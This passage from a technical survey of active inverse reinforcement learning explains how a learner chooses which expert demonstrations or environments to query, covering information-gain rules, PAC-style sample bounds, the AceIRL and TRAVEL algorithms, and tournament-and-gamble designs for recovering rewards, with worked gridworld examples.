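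Some of that gap may come from the robot's mistakes, which led to awkward situations that a competent operator would avoid. Laskey and colleagues therefore asked five participants to reproduce their own remote-controlled movements in the labelling interface. The correlation between labels and movements was 0.60 for rotation and only 0.22 for the arm's extension. This mismatch matters for inverse reinforcement learning because the method treats each action as evidence of what the expert wants.

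*Give Me an Example Like This* (Hou, Hindriks and colleagues, 2024) is the study closest to the choice discussed here. Eighteen people used a joystick to help an agent learn to navigate to a goal. They took less than a third as long to give whole demonstrations, from starts the agent chose, as to give the same number of steps through isolated corrections, and they rated the demonstrations less mentally demanding (4.6 versus 8.3). The agent already had its reward function, so these results concern the teacher's effort, not how well a learner can infer rewards.

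Labelling every state still takes the expert substantial effort, according to the survey *Physical AI* (2026). But demonstrations take effort too. In its simulations, *INQUIRE* (Fitzgerald, Koppol and colleagues, 2022) set the effort of a demonstration at 20, compared with 10 for a choice between two trajectories and 5 for a yes-or-no judgement. *INQUIRE* also notes that repeated demonstrations from the same starting point tend to be nearly identical and so add little. A learner that asks for demonstrations should therefore vary the starting point, and it needs a way to choose the next one.

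### Adding up entropy along the path

Kweon, Hwang and Park proposed a rule for this in 2023. As Bajgar and colleagues describe it, the learner first averages the expert's action probabilities over the posterior, which gives a prediction p̂(a|s) for each state. The entropy of that prediction is

H(s) = −Σ_a p̂(a|s) log p̂(a|s),

and the score of a start s₀ is the expected sum of H(s_t) over all the states s_t in a demonstration from s₀. The learner asks for a demonstration from the start with the highest score.

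The 2023 rule resembles the 2009 entropy rule of Lopes and colleagues, but it measures how hard the expert's next action is to predict rather than how much the policies implied by the candidate rewards differ. An action can be hard to predict even when all the candidate rewards imply the same policy.

Bajgar and colleagues built a 6 × 6 gridworld where this difference leads to a useless demonstration. One corner is a "jail" that the agent can never leave. All five actions have the same effect there, so a Boltzmann-rational expert picks each with probability 0.2, whatever the reward. Each step in jail therefore adds log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits of entropy, the most that five actions allow. With demonstrations of at most 15 steps, the jail scores 34.8 bits, and no other start can score higher.

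The expert then demonstrates 15 random actions in jail. Every candidate reward gives these actions the same probability, so neither the posterior nor the scores change. The learner therefore asks for another demonstration from jail, and in the experiments it never asked for one from any other state.

### Subtracting the expert's own randomness

The cure is to count only the part of the uncertainty that knowledge of the reward would remove. Bajgar and colleagues do this with expected information gain, a standard measure from Bayesian experimental design. Their first rule, Reward-EIG, gives a start s₀ the score

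I(τ; r | s₀, D) = E_r E_τ|r [log p(τ | r, s₀) − log p(τ | s₀, D)],

where τ is the demonstration, r the reward and D the data so far. The outer average runs over rewards from the posterior and the inner one over demonstrations that an expert with that reward might give. The score is the average reduction in the entropy of the posterior over rewards. It also measures how much better one could predict the demonstration if one knew the reward. In jail, knowing the reward is no help, so the score is zero.

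The ten-step corridor shows the subtraction for a single action. Let x be worth 1, let y be worth 0.2 or 0.5 with equal probability, and let the Boltzmann constant be 10. In cell 5, the expert steps towards x with probability 0.78 under both candidates. The entropy of the action is 0.77 bits, but all of it comes from the expert's own randomness, so the information gain is zero. In cell 1, the expert steps onto y with probability 0.67 if y is worth 0.5 and 0.09 if it is worth 0.2. The entropy is 0.96 bits, of which 0.68 would remain on average if the learner knew the reward, so the information gain is 0.28 bits.

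For whole demonstrations there are too many possible paths to add up, so the learner simulates some. Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a workshop paper that preceded the full method, set out the procedure:

1. Sample rewards from the posterior and compute the Boltzmann policy for each.
2. For each possible start and each sampled reward, simulate a few demonstrations.
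3. Multiply the action probabilities along each simulated path to get its probability under the reward that produced it. Do the same for every other sampled reward and take the average over all of them.
4. Average the logarithm of the ratio between these two probabilities. The transition probabilities cancel, because they do not depend on the reward.

Most starting points are poor choices, so simulating all of them equally often wastes computation. The workshop paper treats each simulated path as a noisy measurement of its starting point's score, and runs more simulations where the estimated score plus three standard deviations is highest. Dividing simulations evenly took about twice as many to do as well.

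### Correct, nearly correct or wrong

The second rule, PAC-EIG, is for cases where the goal is a reliable policy and the reward matters only as a means to it. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". A policy meets the PAC criterion for tolerances ε and δ if its regret is below ε with posterior probability at least 1 − δ.

Such a learner can't rely on seeking information about its regret, because it may be certain of its regret without knowing which action is best. Suppose an agent can choose a safe action worth 0 or one of two risky ones, worth 50 and −100, without knowing which is which. The safe action has the highest expected value, and its regret is 50 in either case. The agent therefore has nothing to learn about its regret, even though the safe action is certainly not the best one.

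PAC-EIG avoids this trap by comparing the policy's action with each alternative separately. If the learner's policy is π, the loss from not taking action a in state s is

max{0, Q*(s, a) − Q*(s, π(s))}.

The policy is "correct" relative to a if this loss is zero, "approximately correct" if it is positive but below ε(1 − γ), and "not correct" otherwise. The limit includes the factor 1 − γ because an agent that loses c at every step loses c/(1 − γ) in total. With ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, the limit for one choice is 0.01. In the example with the risky actions, the learner now has to find out which of them is better than the safe one.

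The score of a start is I(τ; E | s₀, D), where E is the complete set of these labels, one for every state and alternative action. Until it finishes learning, the learner uses a provisional policy that takes the action most likely to be optimal in each state.

To estimate the score, the learner samples Q-values from the posterior, computes each sample's labels and groups samples with identical labels. It then simulates a demonstration from each sample. To get the probability of that demonstration given the labels, it averages the action probabilities within the group and multiplies these averages along the path. This is an approximation for demonstrations with more than one action, since a product of averages is not the average of the products. As before, the score is the average log ratio of this probability to the demonstration's overall probability.

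With a hundred states there are hundreds of labels, so at first nearly every sample may be the only one in its group. The labels then identify the sampled reward, and the estimate is the same as for Reward-EIG. The two rules can differ in practice only once samples share labels.

A variant, νPAC-EIG, multiplies the loss at each state by the agent's expected discounted number of visits to that state under its current policy, and keeps the thresholds the same. A bad choice in a state the agent never reaches then counts as no loss.

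The two aims differ when the learner knows the full policy but not the reward, as in the ten-step corridor when y could still be worth 0.05, 0.15, 0.25 or 0.35. Every label is then "correct", so PAC-EIG is zero everywhere. Reward-EIG is not, because how often the expert makes mistakes is evidence about y. With a Boltzmann constant of 10, the expert in cell 1 steps onto y by mistake 2% of the time if y is worth 0.05 and 31% of the time if it is worth 0.35.

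An agent that will later work in the twenty-step corridor needs this evidence because its best action in cell 1 there depends on y. If y is worth 0.25, the mistake occurs 14% of the time, so a few dozen answers could distinguish that value from 0.05 without changing the environment. This requires the learner to know the Boltzmann constant, as Bajgar and colleagues assume it does.

### A bound on the number of queries

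PAC-EIG has an upper bound on the average number of queries the learner needs before some policy meets the criterion. One example setting has 100 states, 4 actions, a discount factor of 0.9, a Boltzmann constant of 4 and both tolerances equal to 0.1.

First, suppose that no policy meets the criterion yet. The provisional policy then has regret of at least ε with probability greater than δ. When it does, at least one of its choices loses (1 − γ)ε or more, because smaller losses at every step could not add up to ε. The state with the bad choice may vary between candidate rewards, but there are only |S| states, so at least one of them has a bad choice with probability δ/|S| or more. In the example, some state has at least a 0.001 chance of a loss of at least 0.01.

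Second, an observation in that state must be informative. The provisional action has a probability of at least 1/|A| of being optimal, since it is the most likely of |A| actions. There is also an alternative that is better by (1 − γ)ε with probability of at least δ/(|S|(|A| − 1)), which is 1 in 3,000 here. If the provisional action is optimal, the expert takes it at least as often as the alternative. If the alternative is better by that margin, the expert takes it at least exp(β(1 − γ)ε) = 1.04 times as often as the provisional action. The expert's answer therefore helps to tell the two cases apart, and Bajgar and colleagues show that its expected information about E is at least

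δκ² / (4|A|²(|A| − 1)³|S|), where κ = 1 − exp(−β(1 − γ)ε).

Third, there is only so much to learn. The provisional policy can change during learning, so the proof counts labels for every possible action of the policy and every alternative to it. That makes |S||A|(|A| − 1) labels with three possible values each, and their entropy is at most log 3 times that number. Dividing this by the smallest possible gain per query gives a bound on the expected number of queries:

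4 log(3) |S|²|A|³(|A| − 1)⁴ / (δκ²).

In the example, the learner starts with at most 1,902 bits of uncertainty and gains at least 1.3 billionths of a bit per query, so the bound is about 1.5 × 10¹² queries. Doubling the number of states quadruples the bound, and halving ε increases it by very nearly the same factor.

The bound also applies to whole demonstrations, because a demonstration that starts in a state includes the expert's action there. Without further assumptions, the bound cannot be lower for demonstrations, since every episode in an environment may end after one step.

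Bajgar and colleagues present this as the first guarantee of its kind for an expert who makes mistakes. Melo and Lopes's 2013 bound also allowed for mistakes, but it needs a finite list of candidates that satisfies their chain condition. The newer bound holds for any prior over rewards and accepts a nearly optimal policy. Its main practical implication is that PAC-EIG can always find a state worth asking about until some policy meets the criterion. Strictly, this requires exact scores, because estimates from a few hundred samples are far too noisy to detect a billionth of a bit.

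### Three gridworlds

Bajgar and colleagues tested the rules in three kinds of gridworld, each with 16 random seeds and up to 150 queries. The simulated experts followed the Boltzmann model exactly, and the learner was given the model's constant.

The first was the 6 × 6 grid with the jail. The learner knew the rewards of the goal and the ordinary cells but not those of three types of obstacle, and each query produced a full demonstration. With the rule of Kweon and colleagues, the learner asked only about the jail and learned nothing. With either information-based rule, it had an optimal policy within 10 queries in all 16 runs. The two information-based rules also left similar uncertainty about the reward, which is unsurprising when only three numbers are unknown and all of them affect the best route.

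The second was a 10 × 10 grid where each cell had its own random reward and the agent could start in only two cells. Here each query asked for a single action. By query 50, νPAC-EIG had brought the true regret to zero and met the criterion with both tolerances at 0.1. ActiveVaR and Reward-EIG were about equally good at reducing uncertainty about the reward, but both had higher regret than νPAC-EIG. Plain PAC-EIG did no better than either, so the advantage came from weighting states by how often the agent visits them.

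The third environment was an 8 × 8 grid where the agent could start anywhere and the expert was noisier, with a Boltzmann constant of 2. With single-action queries, both information-based rules led to lower regret and less uncertainty about the reward than every older method except ActiveVaR, which roughly matched them. The weighting matters less here because every cell is a possible start. Bajgar and colleagues also tested demonstrations of up to five steps in this grid. The rule of Kweon and colleagues made little progress after about 50 queries, even without a jail, because it kept selecting states where several actions were almost equally good.

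Fifty queries is far fewer than the bound of 1.5 × 10¹², which rises to about 9 × 10¹² for the 10 × 10 grid because it had five actions. The comparison is not quite fair, since Bajgar and colleagues proved the bound for the unweighted rule, PAC-EIG, and the result at query 50 came from the weighted one, νPAC-EIG. With two starting places, much of the grid hardly matters to the agent and νPAC-EIG can ignore it, whereas the bound for PAC-EIG has to allow for a serious mistake in any of the 100 states. Bajgar and colleagues note that one could replace |S| in the bound with the number of states the agent can reach within about 1/(1 − γ) steps, which is ten steps here.

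Most of the gap, however, arises because the proof combines several worst cases. It assumes that the possible mistakes are spread thinly over all states and alternatives, that each is barely large enough to count, and that every query yields only the minimum information. An expert with a Boltzmann constant of 4 who chooses between two actions whose values differ by 0.01 picks the better one 51% of the time, and it takes thousands of answers to distinguish that from 49%. The random grids have few choices this close because most of their rewards lie between −10 and 10, so one answer can settle a choice for which the proof allows more than a billion answers.

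### Demonstrations or separate questions

The workshop paper compared asking for a whole demonstration with asking for a single action in 6 × 6 and 7 × 7 gridworlds. The learner learned more from a demonstration than from a single action. But it did better than with a demonstration when it could ask for actions at the same number of separate states, choosing each state for its information. In the grid with only three unknown rewards, a few states held most of the information, and one action from the right start was nearly as good as the whole path.

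The choice between asking for a whole demonstration and asking separate questions depends on how much of the expert's time each takes. In Hou and colleagues' study, isolated corrections took about 3.6 times as long as the same number of demonstrated steps. If that ratio holds elsewhere, separate questions save time only when they need less than about a third as many actions.

Sampling from the posterior took about five minutes per query in the 10 × 10 grid, and computing the scores takes little time by comparison. To make larger problems feasible, *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) replaces the sampling with a neural network that estimates the mean, spread and correlations of the Q-values. The learner can then compute the reward from the Q-values in one step, without solving a new decision problem for each candidate. The paper applies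 the method to a lunar lander, simulated motorway driving and two Atari games, and also uses it to choose starting states. In the two gridworld papers, by contrast, the learner knows the transition rules exactly and relies on them to simulate where each demonstration would lead.

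## Querying the expert while exploring an unknown environment

A robot in an unfamiliar building does not know the transition rules, and it must also reach a place before it can ask what the expert would do there.

Even a clear answer is hard to interpret without these rules. Suppose that half of all steps in the six-step corridor fail and leave the walker in the same cell. Each extra step of distance then multiplies a reward's value by 0.818 on average, instead of 0.9. If the expert in cell 1 heads for x, y must be worth less than 0.448 times x, compared with 0.656 when every step succeeds. A learner that does not know how often steps fail cannot tell which bound applies.

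### Errors from the dynamics and from the policy

Metelli, Ramponi and colleagues (2021), in *Provably Efficient Learning of Transferable Rewards*, calculated how such gaps in knowledge affect the inferred reward. They start from an explicit formula for the feasible reward set. A reward r makes the expert's policy π optimal if and only if there is a number V(s) for every state and a non-negative number ζ(s, a) for every state and action such that

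r(s, a) = −ζ(s, a) 1{π(a|s) = 0} + V(s) − γ Σ_s′ T(s′|s, a) V(s′).

The indicator 1{π(a|s) = 0} equals 1 if the expert never takes action a in state s, and 0 otherwise. V(s) is the value of state s, and ζ(s, a) is how much the expert would lose by taking an action outside its policy.

A learner has to replace π and T with estimates π̂ and T̂. For any true feasible reward r, one can keep the same V and ζ and insert the estimates, which gives a reward r̂ in the estimated set. The two differ by at most

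|r(s, a) − r̂(s, a)| ≤ ζ(s, a) 1{π(a|s) = 0, π̂(a|s) > 0} + γ |Σ_s′ (T − T̂)(s′|s, a) V(s′)|.

The first part comes from the policy and is positive only where the learner wrongly believes that the expert takes an action. If the expert always takes the same action in a given state, one answer there removes this part. The second part comes from the environment's dynamics and shrinks only with the square root of the number of samples, so halving it takes four times as many. When the expert is deterministic, nearly all the samples therefore go into learning the dynamics.

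### Sampling from a simulator

Metelli and colleagues give the learner a generative model, a simulator that it can query at any state and action. Each query returns a next state and the expert's action in the queried state. The learner doesn't have to travel to a state to query it, so it can sample a remote state as easily as a nearby one.

The simplest strategy samples every state and action equally often. The learner wants to use the reward in a target environment whose dynamics it knows, and where its estimates of optimal Q-values should be off by at most ε. Apart from constants and logarithms, it needs at most

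γ²R²SA / ((1 − γ)²(1 − γ′)²ε²)

samples, where S and A are the numbers of states and actions, R is the largest possible reward, and γ and γ′ are the discount factors of the two environments. If both are 0.9 and R and ε are 1, this comes to 8,100 samples per state and action.

Their second algorithm, TRAVEL, takes fewer samples of clearly bad actions. It picks one reward from the estimated set, finds all policies that are nearly optimal for it in the target environment, and samples where errors would affect those policies most. In the 2021 tests, on a chain of six states with ten actions, TRAVEL reached near-optimal performance with less than half the samples that uniform sampling needed, although it did worse at the very start.

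The guarantee for the target environment depends on the strong assumption that every reward feasible in the first environment is also feasible in the target. The corridor violates this assumption. If y is worth half as much as x, the expert in cell 1 goes to x on the firm floor and to y on the slippery one. A reward with y at 0.1 times x explains the first choice but not the second. The assumption therefore removes the experimental ambiguity in advance. Metelli and colleagues consider it unavoidable in their setting, and mention observing the expert in several environments as one way to do without it.

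### Two requirements for the estimated set

*Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Krause and Ramponi, 2022) removes the need for a simulator. Its algorithm, AceIRL, runs in undiscounted episodes that all start in the same state and last H steps. At each step, the learner observes the expert's action for the learner's current state, but chooses its own action and so decides where to go next.

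AceIRL aims for an estimated feasible set that meets two conditions with probability at least 1 − δ:

1. For every true feasible reward, the estimated set contains a reward whose optimal policies lose at most ε under the true one.
2. For every reward in the estimated set, some true feasible reward is similarly close.

Lindner and colleagues compare these conditions to recall and precision. The second condition rules out a learner that meets the first by returning every conceivable reward.

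As printed, however, the second condition does not rule it out. The condition compares the two policies under any true feasible reward we choose, and the zero reward is always feasible. Every policy earns zero under that reward, so every estimated reward satisfies the condition. Metelli and colleagues' corresponding result avoids this problem by comparing the policies under the estimated reward.

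### Exploring where the reward is uncertain

AceIRL keeps a confidence width for every state s, action a and step h, which bounds the error in the reward there:

C(s, a, h) = (H − h) R min(1, 2√(2ℓ/n)), with ℓ = log(24SAHn²/δ).

Here n is the number of times the learner has taken action a in state s at step h. The factor (H − h)R is the most the agent could earn in the remaining steps.

A wide interval matters only if the agent can get there. The greedy version of AceIRL therefore adds up widths along possible routes, working backwards from the last step:

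E(s, a, h) = min{(H − h)R, C(s, a, h) + Σ_s′ T̂(s′|s, a) max_a′ E(s′, a′, h + 1)}.

This is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with the confidence width as its reward. The learner follows the route with the largest total width, updates its estimates and plans again. It stops when 4E is at most ε for every action in the starting state. The factor of 4 is there because the proof compares two policies and, for each, replaces first the true dynamics and then the true reward with an estimate. Each replacement adds an error of at most E.

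If the greedy version explores for 50 episodes before planning again, it repeats the same policy all 50 times, even if the first ten removed most of the uncertainty about that route. It also explores routes that no sensible policy would take.

The full version corrects both. It predicts how often a policy would visit each state during the next batch of episodes, adds those visits to n, and chooses the policy that will leave the least uncertainty afterwards. It also counts only uncertainty that affects plausibly optimal policies. It finds these by using any inverse reinforcement learning algorithm to pick a reward from the estimated set, then keeping the policies whose value under that reward falls short of the best by at most ten times the current error bound. The learner can find the exploration policy by convex optimisation, but must solve a new problem for every batch.

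### The bound and its terms

Lindner and colleagues prove that AceIRL needs at most

Õ(min{H⁵R²SA/ε², H⁴R²SA ε₋² / (g²ε²)})

samples, where each step of an episode is one sample and Õ hides constants and logarithms. The first term also holds for the greedy version, and for uniform sampling with a simulator.

Uniform sampling shows where the fifth power of H comes from. Each width is at most 2HR√(2ℓ/n), and the errors can add up over H steps. To keep 2H²R√(2ℓ/n) below ε/2, the learner needs n = 32H⁴R²ℓ/ε² samples for each combination of state, action and step. There are SAH combinations, so the total is 32SAH⁵R²ℓ/ε² samples.

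The second term depends on the problem through g, the smallest gap in value between an optimal and a non-optimal action under the true feasible reward closest to the learner's current pick. A small gap makes the best action hard to identify. If batches are small, the error bound before the last batch, ε₋, stays close to ε, so the ratio ε₋/ε is about 1. The second term then becomes H⁴R²SA/g², which no longer grows as ε shrinks, and it is smaller than the first term whenever g exceeds ε/√H. Since g depends on the reward the learner picks, an algorithm that prefers wide margins between actions, as Ng and Russell's does, should help.

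### Four Paths and other tests

Lindner and colleagues tested AceIRL in 2022 with simulated deterministic experts. Their Four Paths environment has a central starting state and four paths of ten states each. One path ends in a reward of 1. Each path has its own random probability, up to 30%, that an action fails and moves the agent in the opposite direction. An episode lasts 20 steps.

The table gives the average number of samples taken before the normalised regret of the learner's policy fell below 0.4, where the best policy scores 0 and the worst scores 1. The first two methods use a simulator.

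| Environment (episodes per batch) | Uniform sampling | TRAVEL | Random exploration | AceIRL, greedy | AceIRL, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four Paths (50) | 1,900 | 1,560 | 17,840 | 24,180 | 10,780 |
| Double Chain (50) | 1,980 | 1,120 | 23,640 | 16,240 | 11,580 |
| Chain (1) | 78 | 76 | 161 | 153 | 142 |
| Gridworld (1) | 43 | 35 | 45 | 46 | 48 |
| Random problems (1) | 22 | 27 | 22 | 23 | 21 |

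In Four Paths, full AceIRL needed about 40% fewer samples than random exploration, while the greedy version needed more than either. Larger batches made the greedy version worse, and with 200 episodes per batch it needed 52,000 samples, compared with 16,160 for full AceIRL. Access to a simulator saved more samples than any exploration strategy, since uniform sampling with the simulator needed less than a fifth as many as full AceIRL. The theoretical bounds for these two methods are of the same order, but they describe the worst case and leave out constants.

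The methods hardly differ in the random problems, where any action can lead to any of the nine states and a learner needs no strategy to reach them. Each episode has ten steps, so every learner that had to explore passed the threshold after about two episodes.

AceIRL passed the threshold in Four Paths long before its guarantee could apply. With δ = 0.1, a confidence width falls below its maximum only after 193 visits to the same state-action pair at the same step. AceIRL needed 539 episodes on average, enough for at most two of the 164 state-action pairs to get that many visits at any one step. The optimisation still works with so few visits because it uses the widths without their upper limit.

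These figures are also a poor measure of the expert's workload. AceIRL receives an expert action with every sample, so 10,780 samples mean 10,780 answers. But Four Paths has only 820 combinations of state and step, and a deterministic expert always gives the same answer for a given combination. The learner could store the answers and ask far less often while still exploring to learn the dynamics. The bound for PAC-EIG, by contrast, counts only queries to the expert, because its learner already knows the dynamics.

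### How many samples any learner needs

In *A Lower Bound for the Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Komanduru and Honorio (2021) consider the modest goal of finding a single reward under which the expert's policy is strictly optimal. They construct a family of problems with n states, two actions and rewards that depend only on the state. The learner has to estimate the transition rules from one long trajectory, and fails at least half the time if that trajectory is shorter than on the order of n log n steps. The bound is weak, since for 1,000 states their formula gives about 808 steps, which is less than one visit per state.

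Learning the whole feasible set is harder. Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that for some problems any learner with a simulator needs on the order of

(H³SA/ε²)(log(1/δ) + S)

samples, or H² in place of H³ if the transition rules are the same at every step. Here ε is the largest error in any single reward value. Such an error can grow by a factor of order H when it carries over to the value of a policy, so one cannot compare the powers of H directly with those in AceIRL's bound.

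The proof combines two kinds of hard problem. In one, every action leads to a good or a bad state with equal probability, except for a single action that is slightly more likely to lead to the good one. The learner has to try all the actions many times to find it, which gives the log(1/δ) part. In the other, each action can lead to about S different states and makes some of them slightly more likely than others. An agent with one known reward needs only the average value of the next state. A learner that must recover the whole set of rewards needs all of these probabilities, because each pattern of errors in them matters for some reward in the set. This gives the additional factor of S.

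The earlier bounds for TRAVEL and AceIRL lack that factor because they compare the estimated set with a reward fixed in advance, as the 2023 paper points out. The paper adds that AceIRL may recover rewards outside any preset range.

Uniform sampling achieves the 2023 rate up to constant and logarithmic factors. With a simulator, no choice of queries can therefore improve the worst-case order of the sample count, and any gain has to come from the structure of a particular problem. But the constants are large. For an environment the size of Four Paths, with ε = 0.1 and δ = 1/32, the lower bound is about 127,000 samples and the upper bound is about 28 billion.

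In *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?*, Zhao, Wang and Bai (2023) study a learner without a simulator. The learner first explores to find a policy that covers the environment well, then collects data with that policy and subtracts a penalty from the reward where data are scarce. It can use either the expert's action or a yes-or-no answer to whether the expert might have taken the learner's action. The learner needs at most on the order of H⁴S²A/ε² episodes, and Zhao et al. prove a lower bound of order H³SA min(S, A)/ε². The upper bound holds only for ε below H⁻⁹(SA)⁻⁶, which is about 10⁻²⁵ for Four Paths.

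Zhao and colleagues also criticise AceIRL's measure of accuracy for not properly accounting for errors in the estimated dynamics. They construct pairs of problems that are identical by that measure but a distance of 1 apart by their own. When they apply AceIRL's analysis to all feasible rewards at once, the rate also becomes H⁴S²A/ε² episodes, or H⁵S²A/ε² samples.

*Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) bounds the number of full demonstrations a passive learner needs to see every state the expert visits. If there are K such states, and each appears in a demonstration with probability at least p, then log(K/δ)/p demonstrations are enough to see them all with probability at least 1 − δ. For example, with 20 states, the rarest of which appears in 5% of demonstrations, 120 demonstrations are enough for 95% confidence. If the expert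 is deterministic, a learner that can travel to the rarest state needs only one query there to learn the expert's action.

Recorded data may not be enough to learn the feasible set. *Reward Compatibility* (2025) describes work from 2024 that instead learns the tightest subset and superset the data allow. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers a learner that must also estimate the target environment's dynamics, which Metelli and colleagues assumed were known. To a first approximation, errors from both environments then affect the result, whether the learner fits the reward first or fits everything together. The bounds in this section all assume an optimal expert, but *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) drops that assumption.

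### What the exact feasible set leaves open

All these bounds give the number of samples needed to learn the feasible set, which may still contain many rewards. In Four Paths, a reward consists of 164 numbers at each step, one for every state and action. The formula of Metelli and colleagues has just as many free numbers, with 41 values of V and 123 values of ζ for the three actions that a deterministic expert avoids in each state. If rewards are unbounded, even perfect knowledge of the policy and the dynamics only restricts the 123 values of ζ to be nonnegative.

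The learner must still pick a reward from this set, and the choice matters even in the environment where it collected its data. In the 2021 tests on random problems, Metelli and colleagues combined TRAVEL with four ways of picking a reward. The error from random picks fell as the estimated set became more accurate, but it reached near zero less readily than the error from picks based on a criterion such as the widest margin between actions.

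## Identifying a reward by free choice of environments

Amin and Singh asked in 2016 how far a learner can shrink the feasible reward set by choosing the environments. In their first setting, the learner can choose any transition probabilities, but the states and actions stay fixed. The reward depends only on the state. The expert acts optimally in every environment, and the learner sees the full policy.

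Such a learner can recover any non-constant reward to any precision, up to a scale and shift that no experiment can determine. With d states, it needs on the order of log(d/ε) environments to keep errors in the rescaled rewards to at most ε.

### A tournament between states

The learner first looks for the best state, whose rescaled reward is 1, and the worst state, whose rescaled reward is 0. It finds the best state with a knockout tournament, pairing up the states and building an environment in which the expert can either stay in a state or move to its partner. If the expert stays in s and moves from s′ to s, then the reward of s is at least as high as that of s′. This holds for any discount, because the expert is choosing between staying in one state forever and staying in the other forever.

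The learner can compare all the pairs in a single environment, so each environment halves the number of candidates. It finds the worst state in the same way, by keeping the less preferred state from each pair.

Suppose four states, A, B, C and D, have rescaled rewards of 0, 0.30, 0.75 and 1, and the learner does not know these values. The first environment pairs A with B and C with D. The expert moves from A to B and from C to D, so the second environment pairs B with D. The expert moves to D, so D is the best state. The learner uses two more environments to identify A as the worst.

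The learner could do without those two environments. After the first environment, it knows that the worst state is A or C, so it can compare A with C and B with D in the second. Amin and Singh run the two searches separately, which at most doubles the length of the tournament.

### A gamble between the best and the worst

The learner now makes A and D inescapable and gives the expert two actions in each of the other states. One is to stay. The other is a gamble that leads to D with probability p and to A with probability 1 − p. An expert who stays in B receives B's reward at every later step, while one who gambles receives p on average. The expert therefore gambles only if

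p R_max + (1 − p) R_min ≥ R(s),

where R_max and R_min are the rewards of the best and worst states. After rescaling, this is simply p ≥ R(s).

In a corridor, the learner could compare two rewards only at whole powers of 0.9. Here it can set p to any number between 0 and 1, so it can begin at 0.5 and keep halving the interval that contains the reward. The tournament took up the first four environments, and the next four go like this:

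| Environment | p in B | Expert in B | B is between | p in C | Expert in C | C is between |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5 | gambles | 0 and 0.5 | 0.5 | stays | 0.5 and 1 |
| 6 | 0.25 | stays | 0.25 and 0.5 | 0.75 | gambles | 0.5 and 0.75 |
| 7 | 0.375 | gambles | 0.25 and 0.375 | 0.625 | stays | 0.625 and 0.75 |
| 8 | 0.3125 | gambles | 0.25 and 0.3125 | 0.6875 | stays | 0.6875 and 0.75 |

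In environment 6 the gamble in C is worth the same as staying, so the expert could have chosen either. The tie does no harm, because 0.75 is an endpoint of the remaining interval whichever the expert chooses.

After six halvings each interval is 1/64 wide, so its midpoint is less than 0.01 from the true reward. The learner estimates 0.305 for B and 0.742 for C. Ten environments are enough: two for the best state, two for the worst and six for the halvings.

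The number of halvings does not depend on the number of states, because each environment offers a separate gamble in every state and the policy shows the agent's choice in each one. Extra states only lengthen the tournament, where doubling the number of states adds one environment to each of the two searches. For an accuracy of 0.01, a problem with 1,000 states takes 10 + 10 + 6 = 26 environments, and one with a million states takes 20 + 20 + 6 = 46.

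The learner can't do much better than six halvings, because the expert's choice between two actions in a state carries at most one bit, and placing a number between 0 and 1 to within 0.01 takes between five and six bits. The learner can avoid the tournament more easily, if it can also add known bonuses to the states. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) showed that it then needs only on the order of log(1/ε) tasks.

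### If the learner sees only demonstrations

The expert has to reveal more than the number of environments suggests. With 1,000 states, each policy consists of 1,000 actions. A demonstration in the same environment would reveal only one of them, because an expert who starts in B either stays there or jumps to A or D, and never visits C. Six halvings for each of the 998 states would therefore take 5,988 demonstrations.

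Amin and colleagues later called it unrealistic to assume that the learner sees the full policy when the expert can't reach some states from its starting point. They ask instead for the share of time the expert spends in each state, giving later steps less weight. In the gamble environments, this change doesn't reduce the work, because someone still has to start the expert in every state to measure those shares.

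### If the expert makes mistakes

A binary search cannot recover from a wrong answer. Suppose the expert is Boltzmann-rational with a constant of 10 and a discount of 0.9, as in the earlier corridor examples. When the learner first offers a 50% gamble in B, the expert should accept, but staying for one step loses only 0.9 × (0.5 − 0.3) = 0.18, because the same gamble will be available on the next step. The expert therefore stays by mistake 14% of the time. When that happens, the learner concludes that B is worth at least 0.5. Even if all other answers are correct, its final estimate is 0.508 instead of 0.30.

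The expert much more rarely makes the opposite mistake of accepting a gamble it should refuse. An expert who gambles cannot go back, so it loses 1.8 by accepting a gamble whose p is 0.2 too low, and this expert almost never does that. Most mistakes are therefore refusals, which raise the estimated rewards.

The learner can repeat each offer and take the majority answer, but this takes more repeats as p gets closer to the reward, because the expert's choice approaches a coin toss. Gretta and Price (2023), in *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities*, study this kind of search using n coins sorted by their unknown chance of landing heads. The task is to find where that chance crosses a target, to within a margin ε. Karp and Kleinberg had shown that this takes on the order of log(n)/ε² flips. For a target of 50%, Gretta and Price reduce the leading term to about ln(n)/(2ε²), the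 lowest possible.

In the example, each possible value of p is a coin, and the expert accepts a gamble that is 0.01 better than B with probability only 0.52. With 64 possible values of p, the formula gives about 4,000 answers per state instead of six. A learner that knows the Boltzmann constant needs far fewer if it offers gambles slightly worse than B. The expert accepts 29% of the time if p is 0.01 too low and 14% if it is 0.02 too low, so a few dozen answers would locate the reward fairly well.

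### If the expert dislikes risk

The gamble measures reward correctly only if the expert cares about the average outcome and not about risk. In *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes*, Lazzati and Metelli (2024) point out that most models in inverse reinforcement learning assume this, although people often care about risk. In their model, the expert maximises the average of U(G), where G is the total reward and U is an increasing function. If U flattens as G grows, the expert is risk-averse.

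If U is the square root and we ignore the reward the expert collects on the step when it chooses, the expert accepts the gamble in B only if p is at least √0.30 ≈ 0.548, and in C only if p is at least √0.75 ≈ 0.866. The learner outputs these two numbers as the rewards. The tournament still gives the right order because its transitions are deterministic, and Lazzati and Metelli prove that U does not affect behaviour in that case.

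For the same reason, the inferred rewards fail in a new deterministic environment. Suppose C is six steps further away than B and the steps between give no reward. The expert compares 0.30 with 0.75 × 0.9^6 = 0.40 and goes to C, but an agent with the inferred rewards compares 0.548 with 0.866 × 0.9^6 = 0.46 and goes to B.

A risk-averse expert's choice in a given state may also depend on how much they have already earned. Lazzati and Metelli describe a choice between €50 for certain and a gamble that pays €150 or nothing. They expect most people to gamble if they have already earned €1,000, but to take the €50 if they have earned nothing. A policy that assigns one action to each state cannot represent this behavior.

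### Choosing from a limited set of environments
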